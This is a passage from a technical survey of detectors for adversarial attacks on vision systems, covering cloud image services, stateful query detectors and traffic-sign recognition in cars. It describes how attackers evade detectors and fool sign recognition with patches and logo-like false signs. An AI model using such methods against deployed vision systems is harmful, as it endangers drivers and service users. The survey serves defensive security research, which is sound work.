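| MagNet | 2 | 1.4 s | 7–60% | 5% |
| Randomised smoothing | about 1,000 | 700 s | 59–76% | 11–15% |
| Falcon | 2 | 1.6 s | 78–96% | 5% |

Shen and colleagues summarise Falcon's true positive rate as about 80%, which is close to the lowest figure in their table. The average over all services and attacks is 87%. The false positive rate of 5% is based on only five of 100 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If attacks were rare, nearly all alarms would be false even at exactly 80% and 5%, the rates in the previous section's example.

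Falcon takes about 0.2 seconds per image when the recognition model runs on a local computer. With Baidu's service it took 1.6 seconds, mainly because of communication with the cloud. Shen and colleagues suggest installing Falcon next to the recognition model to avoid the delay, but that would require the provider's cooperation, which Falcon was designed not to need.

### Attackers who know about Falcon

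Shen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew every detail of both Falcon and the recognition model. Confining the changes to the regions that Falcon spares lowered its true positive rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. Attacks that aimed to mislead the model and evade Falcon at the same time were more successful. Falcon flagged 60 to 88% of them when it had well-matched training data, and 52 to 75% when only some of the labels were available, as with a commercial service.

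Tramèr's check gives no reason to doubt these figures. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the lowest true positive rate was 66%. That implies a classifier with 56% accuracy for changes half as large, which is well below the accuracy of the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison.

A rate of 52% is still weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance, the attacker would need about two on average. An attacker on a real service would not have the model's details, though. All of the informed attacks ran against a local network, so their success rate on the six services is unknown.

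### Images that Falcon may not suit

Falcon's premise fails for attacks that don't keep their changes small. Shen and colleagues pasted adversarial patches into 3,000 photographs, covering 6 to 10% of each image, and found that the manipulated image sometimes tolerated as much noise as the genuine one, or more. A patch can push an image so far past the boundary between labels that a little noise doesn't change the label. Shen and colleagues gave no detection rate for patches and did not test printed patches in front of a camera.

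Shen and colleagues give face recognition in hospitals and banks as an example of where customers might need such a check, but the six services labelled general photographs. Falcon flagged about a third of manipulated celebrity faces when trained on ImageNet and 91% when trained on faces, though the face-trained version flagged at most 16% of manipulated images in the other datasets. A customer would therefore need a detector trained on its own kind of image. Shen and colleagues leave services that return a label without a confidence score to future work, although a version of Falcon that ignored the scores lost only 3 to 5 percentage points in the laboratory.

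### Detectors that compare queries

Falcon checks each image separately. Other detectors look for signs that someone is preparing an attack. An attacker who can't see inside a model may have to send it thousands of slightly different images, adjusting each one based on the previous result. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries to recognise this pattern. The detector compares each new image with the most similar earlier ones from the same account and bans the account if they are too close.

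Banning accounts doesn't stop an attacker who has several. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attacker faced a different detector and moved to a new account after every ban. That detector caught 6 of 328 queries, the model answered the other 322, and the attack succeeded. The paper's own detector, also called Blacklight, therefore searches one store of queries from all accounts.

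Comparing whole images would be too slow for a service with millions of queries a day, so Blacklight reduces each image to a fingerprint. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) set out the steps in an earlier version of the paper. Blacklight rounds the pixel values, which removes very slight changes, and puts them in one long row. It cuts the row into overlapping segments and applies a one-way hash to each, turning it into a number from which the segment can't practically be recovered. The top 50 hashes in numerical order form the fingerprint. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 segments of 20 values each. Changing one value affects at most 20 segments, so a near-copy keeps almost all of the original's fingerprint. Blacklight flags an image if it shares more than a set number of hashes, for instance 25, with any earlier image.

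In the 2022 tests, Li and colleagues tried eight attacks on Blacklight. It detected all of them, seven within 2 to 9 queries, and rejecting every flagged query reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. But Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers who knew about the defenses could raise their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four query-history detectors, including Blacklight.

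Honest customers can also send similar images, such as near-identical frames from a fixed camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies unexpected similarity between honest queries as a source of false alarms in detectors that compare queries one by one. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derive upper limits on the detection rate under this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

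A query history doesn't help when an attacker computes an adversarial example on a substitute model and submits only the finished image, because that image matches nothing in the store. Li and colleagues leave such attacks to other defences, such as training the recognition model on adversarial examples. On the six services, Falcon flagged 85 to 96% of images from one attack of this type. Conversely, *AdvQDet* (2024) points out that detectors designed for finished adversarial examples can't be applied to the intermediate queries of an attack in progress, which are only partly adversarial.

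The two methods also suit different operators. A provider sees all its customers' queries, but a third party working for one bank sees only that bank's. If an attacker prepares an image through a separate account with the same provider, the bank's checker receives the finished image and none of the earlier queries. The bank would therefore need something like Falcon, while the provider could use both methods.

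### Checking before or alongside the answer

A blocking check finishes before the user receives an answer. In the usual arrangement that Feng and colleagues describe, a query-history detector compares the new image with its store and calls the recognition model only if it finds no close match, so a matched image uses no model query. Falcon needs the model's answer to judge the image, so the third party has to obtain the answer and hold it back until the comparison is complete. Because the noise depends only on the image, Falcon could send both copies at once to save time, but it would still use two queries per image, which doubles the bill if the provider charges for each.

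A check that runs in parallel with the recognition model lets the answer go out immediately. *Outlier, adversarial and drift detection on CIFAR10*, a worked example for the detector library Alibi Detect, shows how to set one up. The deployment software copies each request to a message broker, which forwards it to the detectors while the model replies to the user. In the example, the user submits a picture of a ship partly covered by random noise. The model correctly returns "ship", and a separate log records the image as an outlier.

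Only two detectors run this way in the example. One looks for outliers, meaning unusual inputs of any kind. The other looks for drift, a change in the data as a whole, and gives a result only after 5,000 requests. Alibi Detect also includes a separate attack detector, but the example runs it only on stored images. Like MagNet, this detector compares the model's answer for an image with its answer for a rebuilt copy. If it flags the image, it replaces the image's label with the copy's. On a mixture of 1,600 genuine and 400 manipulated images, this raised accuracy from 74% to 82%. The correction has to happen before the service returns its answer, and it would help less, or even lower accuracy, where attacks are rarer.

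A parallel check suits tasks in which a wrong label does little harm before someone reads the log, such as sorting holiday photographs. False alarms take up staff time but don't interrupt users. If the label is used to open a door or approve a payment, a later alarm can help an investigation but can't prevent the damage. The customer could also show the label at once and delay only the action that depends on it until the check finishes.

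### What the user sees

In Shen and colleagues' design, a user receives the service's label if the image passes and "invalid input" if Falcon flags it. At a false positive rate of 5%, Falcon would flag one genuine image in twenty. An honest user can't tell from the message whether to take another photograph, and a new photograph of the same object may be flagged for the same reason.

Li and colleagues chose to have Blacklight reject only the flagged query, which lets an honest customer carry on with the next image. They considered two harsher responses. Banning the account would make each false alarm do more harm to an honest customer, and attackers could open new accounts. Returning deliberately misleading answers would take more computation, and the operator would have to avoid giving an attacker a useful answer by mistake.

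Shen and colleagues notified the companies concerned that their services were vulnerable, and AWS and Baidu confirmed this. Their confirmation doesn't establish that either company runs an attack detector. The paper reports no adoption of Falcon and leaves open whether any of the six services already checks for manipulated images. A customer can't find out by sending test images, because a check run in parallel would not show in the answer.

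## Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

A car that reads road signs has less time to check an image for manipulation than a customer of an image service does. At 25 mph, it would travel about 18 metres in the 1.6 seconds that Falcon's check takes on Baidu's service. The car's one advantage is that its camera sees each sign in many frames. How the car combines those frames largely determines which attacks work and what an attack detector has to do.

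### Attacks on cars in use

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. The attack used printed speed limit signs with changes designed to be hard for people to notice. Early tests like this each covered a single car model, sometimes unnamed, so they couldn't show how many cars on the road were vulnerable.

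Wang, Xie and colleagues carried out the first large measurement in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested sign recognition in four car models, covering at least 33.2% of the commercial systems sold in the United States in 2023. They published a list of five models, including one decoy, so that readers can't tell exactly which four they tested.

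The tests used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. All the attacks on the cars were hiding attacks, meant to stop the car from recognising a real sign. Wang and colleagues computed the printed patterns with three published methods (RP2, SIB and FTE) on two public object detectors (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN). The patterns then had to work on the cars' own models, which the team could not inspect. All tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. These consistent conditions made the results comparable, but the tests did not cover rain, dusk or headlights.

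An attack succeeded every time against some functions of some cars. But the attacks transferred poorly to other cars and to the other type of sign, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had reported for academic models. The original FTE paper had also reported success against a commercial system, but that result did not generalise either. A pattern on a public road would therefore affect only some of the cars that pass it, but every car with the same software as a vulnerable one may fail in the same way.

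### Why hiding a sign is harder than inventing one

The low success rate may be partly due to a design that Wang and colleagues found to be common in commercial systems and call spatial memorization. Once the car has recognised a sign, it stores the result until it is no longer needed, for instance until the car passes the sign's position. A recognised stop sign therefore stays stored even if a truck then blocks the camera's view of it.

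Suppose that the car records n frames in which it could read the sign, that an attack succeeds in each frame with probability p, and that one recognition is enough to store a sign. A hiding attack must then succeed in every frame, because a single correct reading puts the real sign into memory. A false sign has to succeed only once. If the frames are independent,

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

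chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per frame | Hiding, 5 frames | False sign, 5 frames | Hiding, 30 frames | False sign, 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% | almost 0% | 96% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 59% | almost 100% | 4.2% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 95% | almost 100% | 74% | almost 100% |

With 30 frames, an attacker needs a per-frame success rate of 97.7% for an even chance of hiding a sign, but only 2.3% for an even chance of creating one. At the same per-frame success rate p, hiding a sign over n frames is never easier than creating one, because the probability of hiding it, pⁿ, is at most p, while the probability of creating one, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is at least p. The two are equally hard only if n is 1 or p is 0 or 1.

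Wang and colleagues define two measures of attack success against the whole system: SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which use false signs. They report that the two can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. The usual measure, which counts successes against the recognition model alone, can be wrong by about 50 points. The simple formulas give similar gaps. In the table, with five frames and a 50% success rate per frame, the chances of the two attacks succeeding differ by 93.8 points, and the per-frame rate overstates the chance of hiding a sign by 47 points.

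Treating frames as independent exaggerates the gap between hiding a sign and creating a false one, because neighbouring frames look alike. If a hiding attack works on 90% of frames and each success is followed by another with probability 0.98, its chance of hiding the sign in all 30 frames rises from 4% to 50%. If a false sign works on 10% of frames and each failure is followed by another with probability 0.98, its chance of working in at least one of the 30 falls from 96% to 50%.

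The assumption that one recognition is enough matters even more. Requiring three recognitions in a row before the car stores a sign would protect against false signs but make real ones easier to hide. Again assuming independent frames, the false sign with a 10% rate would succeed in about 2.5% of cases instead of 96%. The hiding attack with a 90% rate would succeed in 97.5% of cases instead of 4%, because a few scattered correct readings would no longer be enough for the car to store the real sign.

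### What memory demands of an attack detector

A detector that filters out suspicious frames one at a time does badly against a false sign, because the car stores the sign if even one frame passes. Suppose the recognition model misreads a pattern as a speed limit in ten frames, and the detector flags each with probability 0.8. If the frames are independent, the detector flags all ten in only 11% of cases. In the other 89%, the car stores the false limit and keeps it even if the detector flags every later frame.

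The car could instead treat a new sign as provisional until the detector has examined several frames, or let a later alarm delete a stored sign. Deletion makes the detector's mistakes more harmful, because the car may already be too close to reread a real stop sign that a false alarm has removed from memory. With a frame-by-frame filter, a single false alarm is usually corrected in the next frame.

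The car also keeps moving while a sign is provisional. Suppose the camera can read a stop sign from 50 metres and the car, travelling at 25 mph, needs 21 metres to brake gently. That leaves 29 metres, or 2.6 seconds, which is about 78 frames at 30 frames a second. The detector must finish its check within that time, mostly using frames in which the sign is still small. The car could wait longer before accepting a higher speed limit, since a delay there only makes the trip slightly longer.

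Many manipulation detectors examine the part of the image where an object detector has found a sign, so a successful hiding attack leaves them nothing to examine. To notice the attack, a manipulation detector would have to search the whole scene for suspicious patterns or have information from another source that a sign should be there. The car's existing memory of signs already helps, though, because the car needs only one frame in which the attack fails.

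### VisionGuard

VisionGuard, the detector that Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems*, adapts the idea behind feature squeezing to road signs. It measures the difference between the model's probabilities before and after a transformation, g and g′, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(g, g′) = Σ g_c · log(g_c / g′_c),

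where the sum runs over all labels c. The divergence depends on the order of the two lists, so VisionGuard calculates it both ways and uses the smaller value as its score.

The four invented signs from the table on feature squeezing would score 0.01 (clean), 0.26 (dirty), 1.03 (fragile attack) and 0.12 (sturdy attack). The detector would flag only the fragile attack at a threshold of 0.43, which comes from one of the road-sign tests. As with feature squeezing, no threshold could catch both attacks without a false alarm.

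VisionGuard's performance depends more on the choice of image transformation than on the formula. Kantaros and colleagues recommend slight JPEG compression for detecting faint digital changes. To detect stickers on signs, they brighten the image, which fades black stickers but leaves the sign legible. They tested this on AdvNet, their own collection of 2,645 photographs of clean signs and 4,007 of signs with black and white stickers. Brightening gave an AUC of 89% with one recognition model and 98% with another, while JPEG compression gave only 66% with the first. An operator who had prepared for digital noise would therefore have detected stickers poorly, even though Kantaros and colleagues describe VisionGuard as independent of the type of attack.

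AdvNet also shows how unreliable a physical attack can be. Kantaros and colleagues placed stickers on stop signs to make the first model classify the signs as "speed limit 35", but it did so in only 3.7% of the photographs. It classified another 37% as "speed limit 55". They found that small changes in the stickers' size and position affected the result. The stickers still reduced the accuracy of both models by at least half.

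Kantaros and colleagues also tested VisionGuard on video that another team had recorded from a moving car for an earlier attack study. That team drove along a straight track at up to 20 mph, used a smartphone to film clean and manipulated stop signs from about 250 feet away until the car had passed, and classified every tenth frame. Kantaros and colleagues report high detection performance and better results than a detector that measures how densely genuine examples cluster around an input. The images were realistic, but VisionGuard analysed recordings and had no influence on the car.

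Dust on the lens is expected to cause few false alarms, because VisionGuard did not distinguish clean images from images with added random noise. This evidence is indirect because the noise test used digits and general photographs, not road signs, and because dust produces blurred spots rather than independent errors in every pixel.

Kantaros and colleagues assume in their tests that the attacker doesn't know about VisionGuard. They justify this by arguing that attacks on both the model and the detector take too long to compute while a car is moving. That may be true of an attacker who changes the camera signal in real time, but it doesn't apply to stickers, which an attacker can design weeks in advance. Kantaros and colleagues themselves describe physical attacks as prepared offline.

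### Voting over a video

*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) extended VisionGuard to whole videos as VisionGuard\*, which examines the most recent frames that contain the sign and raises an alarm if at least half of them look manipulated. For one recognition model, a threshold of 0.43 gave a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 19% on AdvNet. The second model allowed a setting with rates of 95% and 4%.

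Kaur and colleagues prove that a long enough vote improves any detector that is right more than half the time, provided that its errors are independent. If q is the share of frames it judges correctly, the vote is sure to be better once the number of frames exceeds

2[ln 2 − ln(1 − q)] / (2q − 1)².

By this formula, a detector that is right in 90% of frames needs 10 frames and one that is right in 60% needs 81. The paper gives about half as many for both examples, which doesn't match its own formula.

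They then filmed stop, yield and speed limit signs in daylight with a smartphone, starting about 15 metres away. The table gives the share of frames that the detector judged correctly for the first recognition model.

| Sign | One frame | Vote over 30 frames | Vote over all earlier frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop | 87.4% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Clean speed limit 35 | 85.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Clean yield | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |
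| Manipulated stop | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Manipulated speed limit 35 | 95.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Manipulated yield | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

Voting across frames usually helps, but much less than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors and a success rate of 87.4% per frame, a vote over 30 frames of a clean stop sign would be wrong less than once in a million times. The measured error rate for the vote was 9.6%. Errors evidently cluster, either along stretches of a video or in particular videos.

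Voting across frames makes a detector less accurate if it is usually wrong on single frames. Kaur and colleagues applied the same vote to a detector designed for digital noise, which recognised the manipulated speed limit sign in 34% of single frames. When it voted over the whole video, the figure fell to 11%. Voting over many frames can therefore preserve the attack detector's errors as well as the recognition model's.

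The videos were also easier than real traffic because each contained only one sign. The theory assumes perfect tracking from frame to frame. An object detector first had to find the sign in each frame, so the test doesn't cover attacks that hide the sign from the detector.

### A monitor that estimates probability

VisionGuard depends on the recognition model's answers, which the attacker tries to control. A monitor that runs alongside the model can avoid this by examining only the image. In *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor thesis from Karlsruhe, Gasimov (2026) built such a monitor for traffic signs. It estimates how probable each image is among genuine sign images and flags improbable ones. The car could then reduce its automated functions or return control to the driver.

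The estimate comes from a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping h from complicated data to a simple distribution q, such as a bell curve. The probability density of an image x follows from

log p(x) = log q(h(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of h. The last term corrects for the way the mapping stretches or compresses the space around x. A single number shows the principle. Suppose that the brightness of genuine signs follows a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The mapping h(x) = (x − 100)/10 turns a brightness of 110 into 1 and one of 150 into 5. The log density at 150 is lower by (25 − 1)/2 = 12, which makes it about 163,000 times less probable. A real flow does the same for thousands of pixel values at once and also learns how they depend on each other.

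Gasimov compared two designs for a monitor that detects manipulated images. One examines only the image, and the other also examines activations from inside the recognition model. The combined design did much worse, which Gasimov attributes to successful attacks producing activations typical of the wrong label. If the model misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, its activations look like those for a speed limit sign, so the monitor classifies them as normal. The combined design also needed too much computation to run in real time.

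The comparison covered four sets of sign images, several recognition models and three attacks that make small changes to every pixel. Gasimov reports that the image-only monitor detected these attacks reliably. All three were digital, so an attacker would need access to the camera signal to use them on a car. Gasimov lists the monitor's vulnerability to informed attackers as a weakness and leaves patches on real signs to future work. Stickers may be harder to detect than fine digital noise because they look more like the dirt and graffiti on genuine signs.

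### False signs in ordinary surroundings

The attacks in these detector tests alter real signs, but spatial memory favours attackers who create new ones. *Rogue Signs* (2018) described how advertisements and logos could be used this way. Some recognition systems look for sign-like shapes and then classify them, so they sometimes pick up a round logo. This normally does little harm, because the classifier gives the logo a low-confidence label that changes from frame to frame. The manipulated logos in *Rogue Signs* received the same wrong label with high confidence from different viewpoints, so requiring consistent readings would not exclude them.

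*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent version, called DiffSign. Its patterns look like logos or street art to people, but a recognition model classifies them as a particular traffic sign. Ma and colleagues argue that such patterns arouse less suspicion than a defaced sign and don't break traffic rules. They developed the attack with full access to a recognition model and report that it transferred well to two commercial systems from leading car brands. Two systems are too few to show how many cars are vulnerable, but the result covers a type of attack that Wang and colleagues had not tried on their four cars.

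The patterns can also appear on a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle. A detector may get only a few frames of a pattern before the vehicle carrying it turns off the road. The car that misread the pattern may still keep the false sign in memory, and investigators who later inspect the road would not find the pattern.

Attacks on real signs have become less conspicuous too. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches placed along the edge of a sign, leaving the number or arrow clear in the middle, where drivers look. Printed versions worked in tests at several distances and angles. Such an attack has to make the car miss the true reading and register a false one. If the car reads the sign correctly in some frames and wrongly in others, the outcome depends on how its memory handles conflicting readings.

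### Maps and drivers as a second check

None of these studies mentions a carmaker that has disclosed a detector for road-sign attacks. Carmakers may use one without saying so, since describing it would help attackers, but buyers and outside researchers can't assume they do.

A car can check its camera against a map, which a sticker can't change. If the map contains a stop sign that the camera misses, the car can slow down anyway, so the check also helps against attacks that hide signs. If the camera reads a speed limit that the map doesn't contain, the car can wait for more evidence. But maps go out of date, and roadworks add real signs that no map contains.

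A detector alarm wouldn't prove an attack even if the map also conflicted with the sign. Suppose that one sign in 10,000 is false, that 95% of false signs conflict with the map, and that 2% of genuine signs do so because the map is out of date. Suppose also that the detector has VisionGuard's 80% detection rate and 19% false-alarm rate, and that its errors are independent of the map's. The chance of an attack would then be about 2%. That may justify ignoring an unexpected increase in the speed limit, but not emergency braking.

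In a car that only displays signs, the driver has to catch any remaining errors. If the dashboard shows a limit of 80 as the car passes a shop's logo, the driver will probably ignore it. A sign hidden from the recognition system is harder to notice because the dashboard shows nothing new, and a driver who relies on the display may miss the real sign too. A warning to "check the speed limit" could help in both cases, but the car can give it only if a map or a detector has revealed a problem.

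## Real-time attack detection on vehicle and aircraft computers

A car or drone has to run an attack detector on a small onboard computer that is already running the recognition model, and the vehicle keeps moving while the computer works. In their 2023 hardware design, *GERALT*, Chen and Ray put the computation needed for detection at more than twice that needed for recognition alone. They made feature squeezing about three times faster by using small detection networks and passing their intermediate results to the recognition model, which could then skip its first layers. The detector still flagged 94.8% of manipulated traffic signs, but the full speed-up needs a custom chip. The systems below are all research prototypes that run on commercially available hardware.

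### Varied copies of one object detector

An adversarial patch works best against the model it was designed for. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to protect cars from patches that hide stop signs and other objects. For each frame, it can generate up to ten altered copies of the car's object detector from new random numbers. The attacker may know the whole design but can't know these numbers, so the patch has to mislead copies that didn't exist when it was made.

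A network that generates the weights of another network is called a hypernetwork. For YOLO-small, the compact object detector in most of the tests, an ordinary hypernetwork would need 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as YOLO-small itself. AdROD's hypernetwork generates only a correction to each layer. If Θ is the layer's original weight matrix, the copy uses

Θ′ = Θ + BA,

where B has only four columns and A only four rows. For a layer with 256 × 256 weights, the hypernetwork then produces 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This shrinks the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters and preserves most of what the original model has learned.

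Different weights alone gave little protection. AdROD therefore also shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image, in an order that depends on the same random numbers. The copies learn to process shuffled images during training, but the shuffling breaks up the patch's pattern. The training images contain no attacks, so the defence doesn't depend on examples of particular ones.

Wu and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of frames in which the model misses, mislabels or badly misplaces the attacked object. On photographs of stop signs with digitally added patches, the rate was 72.8% without a defence. Varied weights reduced it to 61.3%, shuffling to 49.8%, and the two together to 19.5%.

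### How AdROD-I uses disagreement

In that test, the system kept every object that any copy reported, including false detections. Accuracy on clean images fell from 0.562 to 0.424 in mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false ones.

AdROD-I, the more thorough of two operating modes, runs all ten copies on every frame and uses the differences between their scores to decide which doubtful objects to keep. A patch that hides a sign from some copies usually fails against others, so their scores for that part of the image vary widely. The scores tend to vary less for an ordinary false detection.

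In an invented example, five copies give a patched sign a score of 0.05 and five give it 0.45, while a poster that resembles a sign gets 0.32 from five copies and 0.38 from the others. Neither object reaches 0.5, the score at which AdROD-I accepts an object outright, but the variance of the scores is 0.04 for the sign and only 0.0009 for the poster. AdROD-I keeps the ten doubtful candidates with the highest variance in each frame, so it is much more likely to keep the sign. It then adds the objects that the original model finds in the unshuffled image, because shuffling makes some genuine objects unrecognisable.

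These steps raised accuracy on clean images to 0.541, and the attack success rate stayed at 19.5%. AdROD-I treats every frame the same way and never decides whether an attack is under way, so it raises no false alarms. However, the car's computer always has to handle ten copies.

### How AdROD-II decides when to act

AdROD-II runs only the original object detector until an object disappears suspiciously. A tracker predicts each object's position and size from its recent movement. A genuine object usually shrinks, moves behind something or leaves the picture before it disappears. If an object vanishes without doing any of these, AdROD-II keeps predicting its position for up to three frames. If the detector detects the object again in that time, AdROD-II treats the gap as an ordinary missed detection.

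Otherwise, AdROD-II generates copies one at a time and stops once they have revealed every missing object near its predicted position. If the copies repeatedly fail to do this, it issues a warning and switches them off.

AdROD-II therefore raises an alarm when an object suddenly disappears, and responds by running the model a few more times. A false alarm uses computing time but doesn't stop the car, so AdROD-II can tolerate far more of them than a system that brakes at every alarm. In an outdoor test, waiting one frame instead of three lowered the attack success rate from 5.8% to 3.3%, but almost every momentary lapse in detection then activated the copies. Waiting five frames raised the rate to 7.9%.

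### Metres travelled per frame

Wu and colleagues measured the speed of both modes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for vehicles and robots, and compared the results with a deadline of 100 milliseconds per frame, taken from an earlier study of hardware for self-driving cars. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that time.

| Operation | Frames per second | Time per frame | Distance at 50 km/h |
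|---|---|---|---|
| AdROD-II, copies off | 68.7 | 15 ms | 0.2 m |
| AdROD-II, average under attack | 13.9 | 72 ms | 1.0 m |
| Deadline | 10 | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| AdROD-I, ten copies | 5.4 | 185 ms | 2.6 m |

AdROD-I takes nearly twice as long as the deadline allows. AdROD-II meets the deadline on average, but every frame has to meet it. Its average time corresponds to using between three and four copies, and five copies take about 100 milliseconds. When AdROD-II needs all ten, it is as slow as AdROD-I. This happens when the copies don't reveal the missing object, which is also when a delay is most dangerous for the car.

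The wait before activation adds to this. At 30 camera frames a second, the third missed frame arrives 67 milliseconds after the first. With the average processing time added, the system recovers the sign 139 milliseconds after the first miss, when the vehicle has travelled 1.9 metres. With all ten copies, the distance is 3.5 metres.

Whether such distances matter depends on how close the car is to the sign when the patch starts to work. In the outdoor test, the patch had no effect until the camera was 12 metres from the sign. A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop even under hard braking (8 m/s²), so it would have to react to the sign before the patch took effect. At that speed, recognising the sign early and remembering it helps more than reducing the distance travelled during processing by a metre close to the sign.

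### Road and simulator tests

For the outdoor test, Wu and colleagues printed a patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres. Over the whole approach, AdROD-I reduced the success rate to 2.5% and AdROD-II to 5.8%.

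The results were weaker on recordings from a third party's vehicle security challenge. The car drove at 20 km/h, and its wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. For a second patch, the rates were 71.9%, 21.9% and 34.4%. Both modes therefore more than halved each patch's success rate. The percentages are consistent with runs of only 29 and 32 frames, so the difference between the two modes may be due to chance.

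Missing a sign in one frame does not always make a car miss the stop, so Wu and colleagues also simulated the whole drive. Their simulated car processed 20 frames a second as it approached a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h. It started to brake once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without a defence, the car missed more stops as its speed increased. It missed none with AdROD-I, and with AdROD-II it missed only an occasional stop at 40 km/h, because the sign appeared in too few frames for the tracker.

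AdROD-I can't process 20 frames a second on the Jetson, so the simulations at lower rates better represent a real car. At 5 to 10 frames a second and 40 km/h, the car still missed no stops with AdROD-I, but with AdROD-II it missed more than at 20 frames a second. AdROD-I's continuous protection therefore seems safer at the highest speed tested, even though it exceeds the 100-millisecond deadline. AdROD-II leaves more computing power for other tasks when there is no attack.

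### What informed attackers achieved and what the trigger misses

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers it would use. These attackers designed their patches against copies they generated themselves. Their highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for an attacker who knew only the original model. Attackers who also tried to make the copies agree, so that AdROD-I would discard the sign, did no better.

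This is good evidence, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the damage a patch can do. Patches designed against ten copies did worse than those designed against two, and they also succeeded much less often against the undefended model. The search for a patch evidently became too difficult for the method used, and a better method might find more damaging patches. The tests also used still photographs, so they don't cover attacks on the tracker in AdROD-II.

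That tracker can't react to an object that the model has never detected. If the patch already hides a sign from the model when the sign comes into view, and keeps hiding it, the tracker registers no disappearance and the copies stay off. The sign memory in many commercial cars has the same gap, because it also needs one successful detection. In the outdoor test, a car with such a memory could have stored the sign before the patch took effect, so AdROD-II adds least when the model detects the sign early.

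Wu and colleagues suggest running the copies periodically as a fallback. Running all ten once a second would take up 185 milliseconds of each second on the Jetson, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 13.9 metres between checks.

AdROD also doesn't address false signs, which are the easier attack on a car that remembers signs. AdROD-I includes the original model's detections in its output, so a false sign that the original model detects would normally remain there.

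### Removing the patch

A more direct defence is to find the patch and paint over it before the image reaches the object detector. *Segment and Complete* (SAC), by Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), does this in two steps. A small network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. Because it may miss some, a second step fills in the shape. If the patch is a square with sides of s pixels, SAC covers every square of that size that differs from the marked area in at most γs² pixels, where γ is the error it tolerates.

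For example, with γ at 0.2 and a patch of 100 × 100 pixels, the network can misclassify 2,000 pixels. If it marks only the upper 80 rows, SAC is still guaranteed to cover the whole patch. The guarantee holds only if the network's error stays within the limit and the patch has one of the expected sizes and shapes. Against square patches of this size, SAC achieved an mAP of 0.45 on everyday photographs, compared with about 0.14 without a defence, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 0.49.

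Jedi and PatchZero are related methods. Jedi looks for the patch in regions with unusually high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. PatchZero detects manipulated pixels and replaces them with an average colour. Wu and colleagues compared AdROD-I with SAC and Jedi on several attacks, but not with PatchZero. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | Jedi | AdROD-I |
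|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, standard patch | 72.8% | 72.8% | 65.5% | 19.5% |
| Stop sign, smooth patch | 37.5% | 37.5% | 48.3% | 15.3% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 12.4% | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 13.1% | 54.7% | 20.2% |
| Car, freely placed patch | 86.8% | 53.4% | 87.3% | 28.8% |

SAC did better than AdROD-I on the traffic light but had no effect on any of the stop-sign attacks, because their patches were unlike the square, noisy ones it is designed to detect. Jedi made the smooth patch more effective, perhaps because it covered parts of the sign instead of the patch. A carmaker concerned only with stop signs could instead train the object detector on patched stop signs, which protected as well as AdROD-I or slightly better in these tests and adds no processing time on the road. The same model gave little protection against patches on people.

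*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven patch defences under the same conditions. SAC was the fastest, at 44 milliseconds per image. Jedi took 3.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 47 metres, and PAD, another patch remover, took about 30 seconds. These times depend on the software and the computer. A simpler method that smooths suspicious regions took 832 milliseconds in this comparison, but Wu and colleagues' version added only about 10% to the object detector's running time.

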